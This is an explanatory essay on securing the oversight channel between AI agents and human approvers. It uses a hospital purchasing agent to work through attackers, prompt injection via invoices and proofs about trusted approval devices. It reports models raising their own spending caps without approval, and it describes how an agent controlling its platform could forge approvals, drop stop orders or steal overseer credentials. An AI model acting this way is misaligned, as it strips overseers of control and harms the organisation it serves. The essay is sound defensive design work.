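# Threat models for secure communication between AI agents and their human overseers

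## What passes between an AI agent and its overseers

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to pursue a goal on someone's behalf, acting through other programs. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes agents similarly, as systems that use external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. These tools make security a serious matter because an agent that misunderstands a request may send money to the wrong firm, where a chatbot would write a bad answer.

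The model only takes in data and produces output. The harness is the software around it that supplies its inputs, keeps its memory and runs its tool calls. Since every action passes through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum regards it as a natural place for logging and checks. But the harness also sits close to the model, so an attacker who breaks into one machine may compromise both. The Forum therefore sees value in hard limits that sit outside the agent's reasoning and that no text fed to the model can override. An enforcement point is a component outside the agent's control that applies such limits by letting through only authorised actions.

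Overseers are the people with authority to watch an agent, approve or refuse its actions, correct it, or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer can be someone other than the person the system serves. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025) describes a patient who uses a chatbot for mental health support while oversight staff watch the conversation for signs of danger.

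Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. When the agent runs on a distant server, the overseer's understanding depends on the messages that the agent and its surrounding systems send, and the overseer's control depends on the messages they receive in return. The oversight channel is the whole path that these messages take, including the software and devices at both ends.

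A hospital group, for example, might use a purchasing agent to order gloves, syringes and printer paper and pay the suppliers. The agent has no access to the group's bank account. It sends each payment instruction to a separate payment service, which is the enforcement point. The service lets the agent spend up to 100 euros a minute without approval. It holds any larger payment until an overseer, here the purchasing manager, approves it on her phone. The phone is a trusted device, which means the agent does not control it. Even without her approval, the agent can spend up to 6,000 euros an hour, or 144,000 euros a day.

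### Four kinds of message

Ditz and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, model human oversight as a data flow diagram. The AI system sends operating data to the overseers, who send back interventions such as shutdown commands. A privilege boundary separates the two sides because the overseers may intervene on the system but not the reverse. Ditz and colleagues mainly argue that oversight creates a new attack surface, because anyone who corrupts it removes a safeguard. For an agent that spends money, it helps to divide this traffic further into reports, approval requests and their answers, questions the agent raises itself, and orders that stop the agent or change its permissions.

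Reports include logs, alerts and summaries. Overseers compare them with thresholds, legal standards or professional norms, often in aggregate and over days or weeks. The purchasing agent might send a daily list of orders with a one-line explanation of each, and the payment service can send its own list of what it paid. The two lists should match. If they differ, the payment service's list is better evidence because the agent plays no part in writing it.

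An approval request asks a person to allow one particular action before it happens. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, propose a protocol for this that closely resembles the hospital's arrangement. One of their examples is a flight booking:

1. The agent asks the airline's server to book a flight. The server recognises that an agent is calling and looks up a rule that the traveller or the airline set in advance, for example that flights over $100 need confirmation.
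2. The server holds the booking and replies with a set of web addresses, which the agent passes on to the traveller's app.
3. The app opens a page on a confirmation server, where the traveller logs in. She sees the flight number, the date and the price as the airline recorded them.
4. If she accepts, the confirmation server signs the record and sends it to the airline, which completes the booking. The agent, which has been checking for a result, collects it.

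The language model takes no part in steps 3 and 4, so its mistakes cannot turn a refusal into consent. The proposal is still a sketch, and the format of the signatures had not been decided in the July 2025 version. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised the document in October 2025, and it has since expired as a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

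The approver may also be someone other than the customer. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) describes a loan agent that must get a human supervisor's approval before it lowers a customer's interest rate. The approver's answer can also be more than a yes or no. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a single-author proposal, lists six possible answers, including approval with constraints, redirection to another course, deferral and termination.

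A rule triggers an approval request, whereas a question arises only from the agent's own doubt. Suppose an invoice for 80 euros arrives from a familiar supplier but lists an unfamiliar bank account. The sum is within the allowance, so the payment service would pay it, but a well-designed agent asks the purchasing manager first. If an approval request goes missing, the payment service still holds the payment and somebody will eventually ask about it, but a missing question may leave no trace. Sato addresses this with a component outside the agent that records the agent's declared uncertainty and suspends its work until a person decides, even where the rules would have allowed the action.

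Stop orders and permission changes go from the overseers towards the agent. The purchasing manager might halt the agent, remove a supplier from the list or cut the allowance from 100 euros to zero. She can send the order to the harness or to the payment service. The harness can stop the model from running, which also ends any work that involves no payments. The payment service can block the agent's payments whatever state the agent and its harness are in. A careful design would send the order to both.

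### What the channel can promise

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), the IETF's advice to people writing its standards, describes security as a series of related but partly independent properties rather than a single property, and notes that not every application needs all of them. A protection goal is one such property that the design is meant to maintain against a stated attacker.

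*Confidentiality* means that outsiders cannot read the content. A rival supplier who could read the approval requests would learn what the hospital pays for syringes. Sometimes the outsider is the agent. In a bank-transfer example, Rosenberg and colleagues let the customer type the account numbers into the bank's page, so that the language model receives only confirmation that the transfer went through.

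*Authenticity* means that a message comes from the party it names. Without it, anyone could send the payment service an approval in the purchasing manager's name. Everyday channels are poor at verifying senders. Rosenberg and Jennings observe that with a text message, the agent has only the sender's phone number to go by. An authentic message may still come from someone without authority, such as a ward nurse who has no right to approve payments, so the payment service must also check the sender against a list of approvers.

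*Integrity* means that the message arrives as its sender wrote it. Rescorla and Korver describe an attacker who waits for a customer to order goods online and then replaces the delivery address with his own. In the hospital's case, the attacker would change the supplier's account number and leave the rest unchanged.

*Freshness* means the receiver can tell a new message from a copy of an old one. An attacker who captures the manager's approval of a 4,800-euro payment could send it again and have the hospital pay twice. Encryption alone does not prevent this, since the attacker can replay a message he cannot read. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number and accept only one answer to it.

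*Order* means that messages take effect in the sequence in which their sender issued them. Suppose the manager raises the allowance to 500 euros a minute for an urgent delivery and, an hour later, lowers it back to 100. If the payment service applies the two messages in reverse order, the higher limit stays in force, even though both messages are genuine, unaltered and new to the service.

*Proof of who approved*, which security engineers call non-repudiation, means that the hospital can later show a third party, such as an auditor, who made the decision. A signer can claim that someone stole her key, and Rescorla and Korver point out that where the other party controls the display, a person may sign one message while looking at another. The phone must therefore show the payment details held by the payment service, not the agent's description of them. The published proposals differ in who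 signs. In CHEQ the confirmation server signs, so the evidence is that server's record that the user logged in and clicked. Under the scheme in the IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft proposal, a named approver signs the exact action with a key that only she holds, and the signature works once. This is stronger evidence because an auditor can check it without trusting the operator's logs, but it requires every approver to look after a key.

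*Timely delivery* means that the message arrives soon enough to matter. If a stop order takes 40 minutes to reach the payment service, the agent can spend up to 4,000 euros in the meantime.

The last goal is *hiding that communication takes place*. Encryption conceals what the manager and the payment service write to each other, but an observer on the network can still see that her phone exchanged thirty messages with the service at two in the morning, and may guess that something has gone wrong. Traffic analysis is the practice of drawing such inferences from the size, timing, number, direction and endpoints of encrypted messages. Designers commonly do not address it, and Farrell notes in an IETF document on mass surveillance of the internet that the organisation's standards generally do not either.

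### Forged messages and cut wires

Cryptography serves most of these goals well, but it can do very little to ensure delivery. For example, the manager's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a digital signature from the exact text of her approval. The payment service holds a matching public key, which can check the signature but not produce one. If an attacker changes a digit of the amount or writes his own approval, the check fails and the service rejects the message. But the service can only check messages that arrive, so a signature doesn't help if someone cuts the connection.

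Recipients can detect some lost messages. If the manager's phone numbers its messages and number 7 follows number 5, the payment service can detect that number 6 is missing, though not what it contained. If the missing message was the last one sent, no gap appears until another arrives. Acknowledgements confirm to the sender that messages arrived, but a missing acknowledgement could mean either that the stop order never arrived or that the reply was lost. Cryptography can protect the numbers and acknowledgements from forgery, but it cannot ensure that the stop order arrives if a machine along the route blocks it.

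Such machines lie on almost every route. The IETF's *Add initial threat model to security considerations*, draft wording for the encrypted transport protocol QUIC, describes an attacker who can keep a packet from reaching its destination. The two ends must send their packets through this attacker if they want to use that path. In CHEQ, the agent is in a similar position because it carries the web addresses to the traveller's app. It can keep the request from her by dropping them, even though it cannot forge the confirmation server's signature. A second route, such as a telephone call to the payment service's operator, makes the request more likely to reach her, but only if the attacker does not control that route too.

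Denial of service is any act that keeps messages from arriving or from being dealt with in time. This includes dropping or delaying selected messages and flooding the channel with more than it can handle. A flood may also target a person. Sato imagines a procurement agent that sends its approver 47 requests in 90 minutes, until she spends under three seconds on each instead of 45. Rescorla and Korver write that denial-of-service attacks are often very easy to mount and difficult to stop. Handley (2006) notes in *DoS Considerations* that in principle nobody can tell a sufficiently subtle attack from a surge of innocent traffic. For example, a rush of approval requests on the last day of the month may be an attack or just that month's invoices.

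A designer has to decide which of these problems to address, and the threat model records that decision. Rescorla and Korver define it as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have, used both to identify the threats of concern and to rule others explicitly out of scope. An exclusion is an attack that the designer names in the threat model but does not promise to resist. *The Internet Threat Model*, part of a text on the web encryption protocols SSL and TLS, warns that designers who never state which threats they will ignore typically get stuck trying to counter every possible one.

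Delivery is a natural guarantee to exclude. If an attacker controls the network, a designer can still promise that the payment service will reject a forged approval, but not that a genuine one will get through. In much of ordinary computing, this exclusion does little harm, because a shopper whose order fails to go through tries again. A lost approval does the hospital similarly little harm, because the payment service holds the money and the supplier waits. But if a stop order is lost, the agent can keep spending 100 euros a minute.

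## Choosing the attacker

A protocol can resist one attacker and fail against another, so calling a channel secure means little until the designer names the attacker. In a well-known case, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder designed a protocol in 1978 for proving identity over a network, assuming an intruder who controls the network but has no account on it. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) discusses an attack found later, in which an honest user opens a session with a dishonest one. The attack works only because the attacker is a user of the system, and Needham and Schroeder had not claimed to resist dishonest users.

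An oversight channel has five attackers worth considering: a passive observer, a network attacker, an outsider who plants instructions in what the agent reads, an agent that controls the computer it runs on, and an overseer who hands her approvals to the agent. They are listed by how far each one reaches into the channel. Attacks further down the list can take less effort, since planting an instruction may take one email, while intercepting a mobile network takes substantial resources.

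### Attackers on the network

A passive observer reads what crosses the network and changes nothing. He can read the hospital's prices if it sends approval requests unencrypted, but encryption limits him to traffic analysis. He can't forge an approval or delay a stop order. A designer has enough evidence to include him if the messages cross a network the hospital does not run, such as the purchasing manager's mobile network.

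A network attacker can also alter, inject, delay and drop messages. The standard version of this attacker comes from *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). Its "saboteur" can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with any user, and have other users start conversations with him. He can do the last two because he is a legitimate user, unlike Needham and Schroeder's intruder. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) describe a similar attacker and warn that he may be able to read protected messages without breaking the cryptography.

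Dolev and Yao in fact assume that the cryptography is perfect. Nobody can decrypt a message without the right key, and nobody can tamper with the public directory of keys. The remaining weaknesses lie in how a protocol uses its cryptography. In hospital terms, their simplest example runs as follows:

1. The manager encrypts a message so that only the payment service can read it, and writes her name on the outside.
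2. The service is supposed to confirm receipt by returning the same text, encrypted for the person named on the outside.
3. A supplier with his own account at the service intercepts the message, replaces the manager's name with his own and sends it on.
4. The service returns the text encrypted for the supplier, who reads it.

Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part repairs the protocol, but adding another layer of encryption makes it breakable again. Since flaws like these are easy to miss, Dolev and Yao give algorithms that decide whether protocols in two simple families are secure. Dolev and Yao consider only whether the saboteur can learn the secret text, and they note that other kinds of sabotage may defeat the purpose of any protocol. The saboteur can block messages, but blocking counts only if it helps him learn the secret text.

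At the hospital, signatures and unique request numbers stop a network attacker from altering or replaying an approval, but he can still hold back a stop order. Needham and Schroeder admitted that such a powerful intruder might seem extreme, but called this view "the only safe one" for designing authentication protocols. That still seems right, because the designer rarely knows who operates every machine along the route, and well-tested protocols already resist forgery by this attacker. The designer does need some evidence to decide whether the attacker also has a legitimate account. If suppliers can log in to the payment service, the designer should assume that he has one.

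### Attackers at the ends

Encryption protects a message only between the machine that encrypts it and the machine that decrypts it. Suppose the manager gave her approvals on the same desktop computer that runs the agent. Even if the connection to the payment service were securely encrypted, that computer would still display the page she reads, take in what she types and compose the outgoing message. If the agent controlled the computer, it could show her an order for printer paper and send the service an approval for something else over the encrypted connection. Rescorla and Korver generally assume that neither machine has been compromised, but that assumption is in doubt here.

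Keeping the signing key in a chip that never releases it prevents anyone from copying the key. But as Sambrook and Sovio (2026) explain in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, once a signing session is open, the chip cannot distinguish a request that reflects the operator's intent from one that originated in a document the agent read. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-backed agent credentials that nobody has fully built yet, is limited in a related way because most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature.

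The outsider who plants instructions takes advantage of this. He doesn't need access to the network, only a way to put text in front of the agent, such as an invoice line claiming that the supplier has changed banks. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the payment request that reaches the service does come from the hospital's agent, so no signature check will reject it. No person sees the payment first if it is within the allowance, and if it is larger, the manager may not notice the unfamiliar account number on her phone.

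The reason to include this outsider is that most of a purchasing agent's work is reading text written by strangers. Sambrook and Sovio also report that a widely deployed agent framework leaked its keys in response to a single malicious email. In part of their defence, the operator commits in advance to what the agent may sign. Their system compares a fingerprint of each request with that commitment, and refers the request to a person if the operator made no commitment. The hospital could do something similar by giving the payment service a list of suppliers and account numbers that the agent cannot edit.

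An agent that controls its platform is a stronger attacker. The platform is the computer that runs the agent and carries messages between the person and the service. The danger to the channel is the same whether the agent is following a planted instruction or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) adopt this attacker and acknowledge that full control of the platform is a strong assumption. They defend it by citing agents that have escaped their sandboxes and models that can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. In their own tests of a commercial agent wallet, with no attacker present, nine of ten models raised their own spending cap without human approval in at least one run.

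A designer also has good reason to include this attacker if the agent can run commands, read stored credentials or operate a browser on the machine where the manager gives her approvals. A sandbox may well contain the agent, and Breckenridge and colleagues accept that software defences are effective in many cases, but they object to making the approval depend on them.

The last candidate is an overseer who gives the agent what it needs to approve requests in her name. The manager might do this because she is tired of phone notifications, or so that she can blame the agent if a payment goes wrong. The agent might also talk her into giving up a secret. Breckenridge and colleagues cite research that people tend to delegate to agents and may grant them excessive permissions, and that language models can deceive and steer their users.

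Whether to count the manager as a possible attacker depends on what her approval is for. If it protects only her own money, she is entitled to delegate it. At the hospital, she is spending other people's money, and an auditor may later want proof that a person made the decision. The same applies where the law requires human oversight. Breckenridge and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act requires this oversight but doesn't specify how to provide evidence of it.

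### A formal definition of approval

I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", where "inalienable" means that nobody can remove the human's approval. Breckenridge and colleagues describe the approval of an agent's actions with three parties: a human, a platform under the agent's control, and a service that carries out actions. In the hospital these are the manager, the agent's computer and the payment service. An optional fourth party, the trusted entity, is honest and outside the agent's control. It could be a phone, a special chip or a bank branch where people meet in person. In the hospital it is the manager's phone.

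Each channel between two parties carries one of four labels, which fix what the attacker can do to messages on it.

| Label | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes, and alter genuine ones |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes, by injecting messages of his own |
| Secure | No | No |

The attacker can drop or delay messages on every channel. Each channel runs in one direction, so the channel from the manager to her phone may have a different label from the channel from her phone to her. All the platform's channels count as insecure, because the attacker chooses what the platform sends and sees everything it receives.

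An I-HITL protocol has three parts. *Enrol* runs once and gives the service a verification key, *vk*. *Approve* runs for each action *m*, such as "pay 4,800 euros to this account", and gives the service a proof, *π*. *Verify* takes *vk*, *m* and *π* and returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Breckenridge and colleagues define two properties.

*Completeness* means that if all parties follow the protocol, the attacker only watches, and the human approves *m*, then the service gets a proof for which Verify returns 1.

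A protocol is *approval-binding* if the attacker can never produce a valid proof for an action unless the human received a request for that action and approved it. This must hold even if the attacker runs any program on the platform, interferes with each channel as far as its label permits, opens any number of approval sessions, and chooses which requests the human approves from those shown to her.

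A protocol needs both properties to be useful, because a service that rejected everything would be approval-binding and one that accepted everything would be complete. But completeness only covers cases where the attacker does not interfere with the messages, so a protocol can satisfy both definitions even if an attacker can block every approval the manager sends.

### Why approval through the agent's computer fails

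Consider the arrangement without a phone, in which every message between the manager and the payment service passes through the agent's computer. Breckenridge and colleagues call this the plain topology. Their Theorem 4 states that no complete protocol in the plain topology is approval-binding. The proof is short:

1. Pick any payment. The attacker installs a program on the agent's computer that includes a copy of the manager's part of the protocol. The protocol is public, so he knows what she would send in reply to each message.
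2. Whenever the computer should show the manager something, the program shows it to the copy instead. It treats the copy's replies as hers.
3. The attacker runs enrolment in this way, starts an approval session for the payment and has the copy approve it.
4. The payment service communicates only with the computer. The messages it receives are exactly those it would receive if the real manager had approved the payment.
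5. Because the protocol is complete, the service must accept in the honest case. It cannot distinguish the two cases, so it accepts here too. The real manager never received a request, and the protocol is not approval-binding.

The proof holds even if the encryption has no weaknesses and the manager can compute signatures in her head. It also applies to some designs that look careful. CHEQ's confirmation page keeps the language model out of the decision, but if the traveller opens that page in a browser the agent controls and has no other device, she is back in the plain topology.

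The theorem assumes that the parties start without shared secrets, so it does not cover a manager who has a password that the copy does not know. But an ordinary password gives only brief protection, because the manager has to type it into the agent's computer, which then has it too. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) examines a stronger case, in which a person and a server share two secret values that the computer does not know. The person can then securely convey the second value by sending the first, but only once. In practice, the person would read such values from a printed sheet, which Basin and colleagues count as a trusted device.

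### What a trusted device must do

The impossibility argument goes back to Basin and colleagues, who studied when a person can communicate securely with a distant server through a compromised computer, for uses such as online banking and internet voting. They drew each arrangement as a graph, with the human, the computer, the server and an honest device as nodes and the available channels as arrows. The human in their model can compare messages, join them together and make up random values, but cannot encrypt. They then worked out which graphs permit a secure protocol.

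One of their examples uses a device with a small display and a secret key that it shares with the server. If the manager had one, she would type a payment into the agent's computer, which would pass it to the device. The device would display the payment and a short code computed from the displayed text and the key. If the text was right, she would type the code into the computer, and the server would recompute the code to check it. If the computer changed the amount, either the device would display the wrong amount or the code would not match the payment the server received. This gives the manager authenticity but not secrecy, because the computer handles the payment details. To send an arbitrary message secretly, she would have to enter it into the device itself.

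Basin and colleagues also cover messages from the server to the human, such as reports. If the manager starts without shared secrets and has no channel to or from a trusted device, no protocol can give her an authentic report through a compromised computer. The payment service should therefore send the list of payments it made to her phone, and she should not rely on the copy on the agent's computer.

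Their model treats every channel that bypasses the compromised computer as secure, and it lets the device and the server share keys in advance. Breckenridge and colleagues drop both assumptions and label each of the device's channels separately. Their Theorem 7 gives the exact condition. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of the following hold:

- *Between the human and the device:* the channel from the device to the human is confidential or secure, or the channel from the human to the device is authentic or secure.
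- *Between the device and the service:* the channel from the service to the device is confidential or secure, or the channel from the device to the service is authentic or secure.

The manager's phone must be able to show her something the attacker cannot read, or receive something from her that he cannot forge. It also needs one of these two abilities with the payment service. If it has neither with the manager, the attacker can use a copy of her part of the protocol to impersonate her to the phone, much as in Theorem 4. If it has neither with the service, he can run a copy of the phone and enrol the copy.

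Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient by constructing a protocol for each case. If the manager can send the phone a message that nobody can forge, she approves the payment on the phone, and the phone signs it. If she has only a private display, the device shows her the payment with a fresh random code, she types both into the agent's computer, and the device signs once it receives the code. The second method requires the code to stay private, because an agent that could read the display could approve payments by itself. The first method is safe even if the agent can read the screen, provided that it cannot change what the screen shows or give the confirmation.

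This last requirement rules out some familiar devices. A FIDO2 security key is a small device for logging in to websites, and many models have a button but no screen. An agent cannot press the button, but the manager has to rely on the agent's computer to describe what she is signing, so her press proves that she agreed to something but not what she agreed to.

### Attestation and the delegating overseer

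Theorem 7 does not specify how a channel gets its label. Suppose the payment service receives a public key during enrolment, along with a claim that the key belongs to the manager's phone. The agent could have generated the key itself. Key attestation is a signed statement that a particular key was created inside a genuine device. The service can trace this statement back to the device's manufacturer or the maker of its operating system. The statement can also include whether the key can leave the device. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key *extractable* if its user can get it out of the device and *encumbered* if she cannot.

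If the manager is honest, attestation of either kind of key is enough, because she won't copy an extractable key to the agent's computer. If she might delegate her approvals, the service can't rely on an extractable key, because a signature made with it could have come from the phone or from the agent. The channel from the phone to the service then drops from authentic to insecure, and the second condition of Theorem 7 fails. Only a key that is both attested and encumbered satisfies that condition when the manager wants to delegate her approvals.

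Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol *weak* I-HITL if it is secure only with an honest human, and *strong* I-HITL if it is also secure with a delegating one. With a weak protocol, the manager can disown any payment by claiming the agent approved it, and the hospital can't prove otherwise. They classify several products this way, including Ledger's hardware wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys, and Countersign, their own prototype phone app.

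| Device | Property that decides the result | Honest overseer | Delegating overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code by text message or email | No trusted display or input, and no attested key | Fails | Fails |
| FIDO2 key without a screen | Cannot show what it is signing | Fails | Fails |
| Typical push-approval app | Service gets no attestation of the key | Fails | Fails |
| Ledger wallet, key derived from a recovery phrase | Attested, but the owner can copy the key | Works | Fails |
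| Ledger wallet, key that stays in the device | Attested and encumbered, with its own screen | Works, with a purpose-built app | Works, with a purpose-built app |
| Countersign on a phone | Attested and encumbered, with biometric approval | Works | Works |

The two Ledger rows concern the same hardware, but the result depends on whether the owner has a recovery phrase that lets her recreate the key elsewhere. A recovery phrase is sensible for someone who fears losing her savings, but it also lets her give the agent a working copy of the key.

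Countersign is closest to what the hospital would use. The app shows the action and signs it only after a fingerprint or face check. The sensor reports to secure hardware that the agent cannot operate from software. But the result depends on assumptions about the phone. On an iPhone, the service cannot check whether someone has removed the operating system's built-in restrictions. On Android, it can request a fresh integrity check with every approval, but the check does not detect an attacker who has taken over the core of the operating system since the phone last started. In both cases, the service has to trust Apple's or Google's signing keys, and *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges that its own design also depends on vendors in this way.

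Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that a trusted device must be able to attest to its keys because they assume that the device and the service begin with only insecure channels between them. Theorem 7 itself requires a suitable channel, which can come from any source. For example, the hospital's IT staff could register the manager's phone in person before anyone switches on the agent, which would give the service an authentic copy of the key. If the hospital also worried about delegation, the staff would need to know that the manager could not copy the key afterwards.

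Some designers may hesitate to trust the phone, particularly if the manager also has an agent on it. *Securing Interactive Sessions Using Mobile Device through Visual Channel and Visual Inspection* (2010) considers a user who has a camera phone and reaches a server through an untrusted terminal. In one of its models, the phone is trusted. In another, both the phone and the terminal may be dishonest, but they do not work together. That weaker assumption is sometimes easier to defend, for example if the two devices have different suppliers and no shared accounts, but it would be hard to defend if the same agent ran on both.

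### What the model assumes

The I-HITL theorems are *symbolic*, like Dolev and Yao's results, meaning that the attacker can never guess a secret or forge a signature, although a real attacker has a tiny chance of doing either. Breckenridge and colleagues leave a probabilistic analysis to future work. This simplification is probably the least worrying one in the model, because well-tested signature schemes rarely fail this way.

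The assumption that the service is honest matters more. The payment service must decide correctly which payments need approval and then carry out exactly what the manager approved. An attacker who controls the service can pay someone else even if its records contain a valid proof. The theorems therefore strengthen the case for keeping the enforcement point small and well separated from the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues consider extending the work to company systems, and to the infrastructure that runs the most capable models, an open problem, because an agent there may be able to control its own oversight.

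Breckenridge and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot physically touch a device. A manager could build a machine that presses the button for her, but she would then find it hard to claim that the agent had acted without her knowledge. She could also hand an enrolled device to a colleague, which only a biometric check on every approval would prevent. Nothing in the model makes her read what she approves, so Strong I-HITL can show that she approved a payment but not that she considered it. They leave that problem out of scope, along with attackers who selectively block or reorder approvals.

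The hospital can assume a different attacker for each kind of message. For approvals, it should assume the agent that controls its platform, because the agent reads strangers' invoices all day and a forged approval could cost far more than the allowance. It should add the delegating overseer if it wants to use the approvals as evidence against the person who gave them. A network attacker is enough for the secrecy of routine order reports, because the agent writes them and already knows what they contain. Stop orders should travel from the phone to the payment service without passing through the agent's computer, because the agent could otherwise fail to deliver them.

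## Threats the channel must resist

After choosing which attackers to consider, the designer works out what they could do to each message. One checklist for this is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing (acting under someone else's identity), tampering (changing data or software), repudiation (doing something that nobody can later trace or prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Most of these are failures of a protection goal, such as authenticity in the case of spoofing. But no letter stands for replaying or reordering genuine messages, so a designer who uses STRIDE for an oversight channel has to add those two attacks.

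### A map of human oversight

Ditz and colleagues apply STRIDE to human oversight in general. Besides the AI system and its overseers, their data flow diagram includes the system's users, the software the overseers use, the overseers' superiors, and an outside board that issues guidelines. At the hospital, the users would be the wards that order supplies, the software would be the approval app on the manager's phone, and the superior would be the finance director.

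The diagram has five privilege boundaries. Two separate the AI system from its users and from the overseers. The other three separate the overseers from the users, from their own superiors and from the board. Designers can easily overlook the boundary with superiors. An attacker who impersonates the finance director can get the manager to approve a payment without touching the agent or the encrypted connection. The manager's approval is genuine, so the payment service has no basis for rejecting it.

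Ditz and colleagues draw no boundary between the overseers and their own software. But the I-HITL theorems depend on what an attacker can do to messages between a person and her device, so the hospital should add a boundary between the manager and her phone.

Security analysts usually protect three assets: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ditz and colleagues add four conditions that earlier research identified as necessary for effective oversight:

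- *Epistemic access:* the overseers understand the system well enough to notice a problem.
- *Causal power:* they can change what the system does.
- *Self-control:* they decide for themselves, without threats or exhaustion deciding for them.
- *Fitting intentions:* they want the oversight to work.

These additions matter because an attacker can defeat oversight without breaking any of the usual three security properties. A bribed manager sends approvals that are genuine, unaltered and on time. An accurate report can still leave a manager unable to tell whether a payment was sensible.

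Ditz and colleagues based their conceptual analysis on an abstract diagram and an illustrative eye clinic that uses AI to read retinal scans, and they did not measure how often any attack succeeds. In their summary, repudiation threatens eight of the nine assets they list and elevation of privilege threatens only one, but these counts don't show which threat is more likely or more damaging. They recommend that real projects rate each threat by how easy it is to carry out and how much damage it would do.

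### Threats to each kind of message

The obvious target for spoofing is the overseer's login. In the eye clinic, an attacker might email staff, posing as IT support, and ask for their remote-access password. Ditz and colleagues add that a misaligned agent might obtain an overseer's credentials itself and bypass oversight completely. At the hospital, the damage depends on what the attacker forges. A forged approval releases one payment, but a forged permission change raises the limit for every later payment. A forged stop order only halts purchasing until someone notices.

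Tampering is a particular danger for reports. The manager does not see most small payments before they happen, so she must judge them from the daily list. An attacker who deletes a line from that list can hide a payment from her. The payment service should therefore sign the list it sends to her phone.

Ditz and colleagues describe repudiation as carrying out forbidden operations in a system that cannot track them. An agent or a bribed overseer can hide their actions if they can edit their own logs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines what a good log of agent actions must achieve. Each entry links the agent that acted, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later change any of these without a checker finding the altered entry. The payment service's list falls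 short because it shows what the service paid but not which invoice the agent had read.

Ditz and colleagues expect information disclosure attacks to concentrate on traffic between the AI system, the overseers and the overseers' software, because that traffic reveals how the oversight works. A fraudster who could read the agent's questions and the manager's refusals would learn which invoices arouse suspicion, and could write his own to avoid it. This could cost the hospital more than a rival learning its syringe prices.

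Denial of service threatens the overseers' ability to intervene as well as the availability of their software. In the eye clinic, the scanner keeps working when the network fails, but nobody can oversee it effectively.

An AI system that gained the same rights as its overseers could override their orders, which Ditz and colleagues count as elevation of privilege. To guard against this at the hospital, the payment service should accept permission changes only from the manager's phone, never from the agent or its harness.

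The table below pairs these messages with the protection goals and shows the most harmful failure for each message in bold. These choices are judgements about the purchasing agent and could differ for another system.

| If this goal fails | Reports | Approvals | Agent's questions | Stop orders | Permission changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Prices leak | Prices leak | Fraudsters learn what looks suspicious | Little harm | Limits leak |
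| Authenticity | False list reassures the manager | **Forged approval releases any sum** | False question wastes her time | Purchasing halts | **Forged order raises the limit** |
| Integrity | **A payment vanishes from the list** | Money goes to another account | The new bank account goes unmentioned | Full stop becomes a short pause | 100 euros becomes 1,000 |
| Freshness | Old list hides new payments | Hospital pays twice | Old question returns | Purchasing halts again | Old limit returns |
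| Order | Events are hard to follow | Older decision replaces newer one | Little harm | "Resume" takes effect after "stop" | Raise takes effect after cut |
| Proof of who approved | Agent's actions are in dispute | Nobody answers for the payment | Nobody answers for the advice | Dispute over who stopped the agent | Dispute over who raised the limit |
| Timely delivery | Fraud comes to light late | Supplier waits | **Agent may pay without advice** | **Agent keeps spending** | A lower limit starts late |
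| Hiding communication | Little harm | Observer may infer a large purchase | Observer may infer a problem | Observer may infer an emergency | Observer may infer a policy change |

Forgery is the most harmful failure for messages that give the agent authority, while messages that take authority away do the most harm when they fail to arrive. A permission change can be of either kind, since raising the agent's allowance is like an approval and cutting it to zero is in effect a stop order.

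### Building an approval

Suppose the agent asks to pay 4,800 euros for syringes and the manager's phone answers with a signed "yes". The signature proves that the answer came from her phone, but it does not identify the payment, so the agent could attach her "yes" to a different payment.

The signature therefore has to cover the exact action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules contain a similar requirement. For remote payments, the payer's authentication code must depend on the amount and payee she sees, so changing either invalidates it. Kodathala and colleagues argue that a person's approval of an agent's action should likewise cover every detail. They audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents, and could test this property in eight. In four of those, what ran after approval could differ from what the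 person had approved.

A more detailed format comes from Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, which sets out the EP receipts. It is a proposal from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and not an IETF standard. Adapted to the hospital, it works as follows:

1. The payment service writes the action as a structured record, with the amount, the currency, the account and the agent that asked.
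2. It puts the record into a standard layout. The same payment can be written in many ways, and each would otherwise have a different fingerprint.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the record, a short value that changes if any detail changes.
4. It builds an approval record with this fingerprint, the agent, the named approver, the version of the hospital's rules, a random value and an expiry time.
5. The phone shows the manager the payment, checks her face or PIN, and signs the approval record.
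6. The payment service recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and the other fields, marks the random value as used, and pays.

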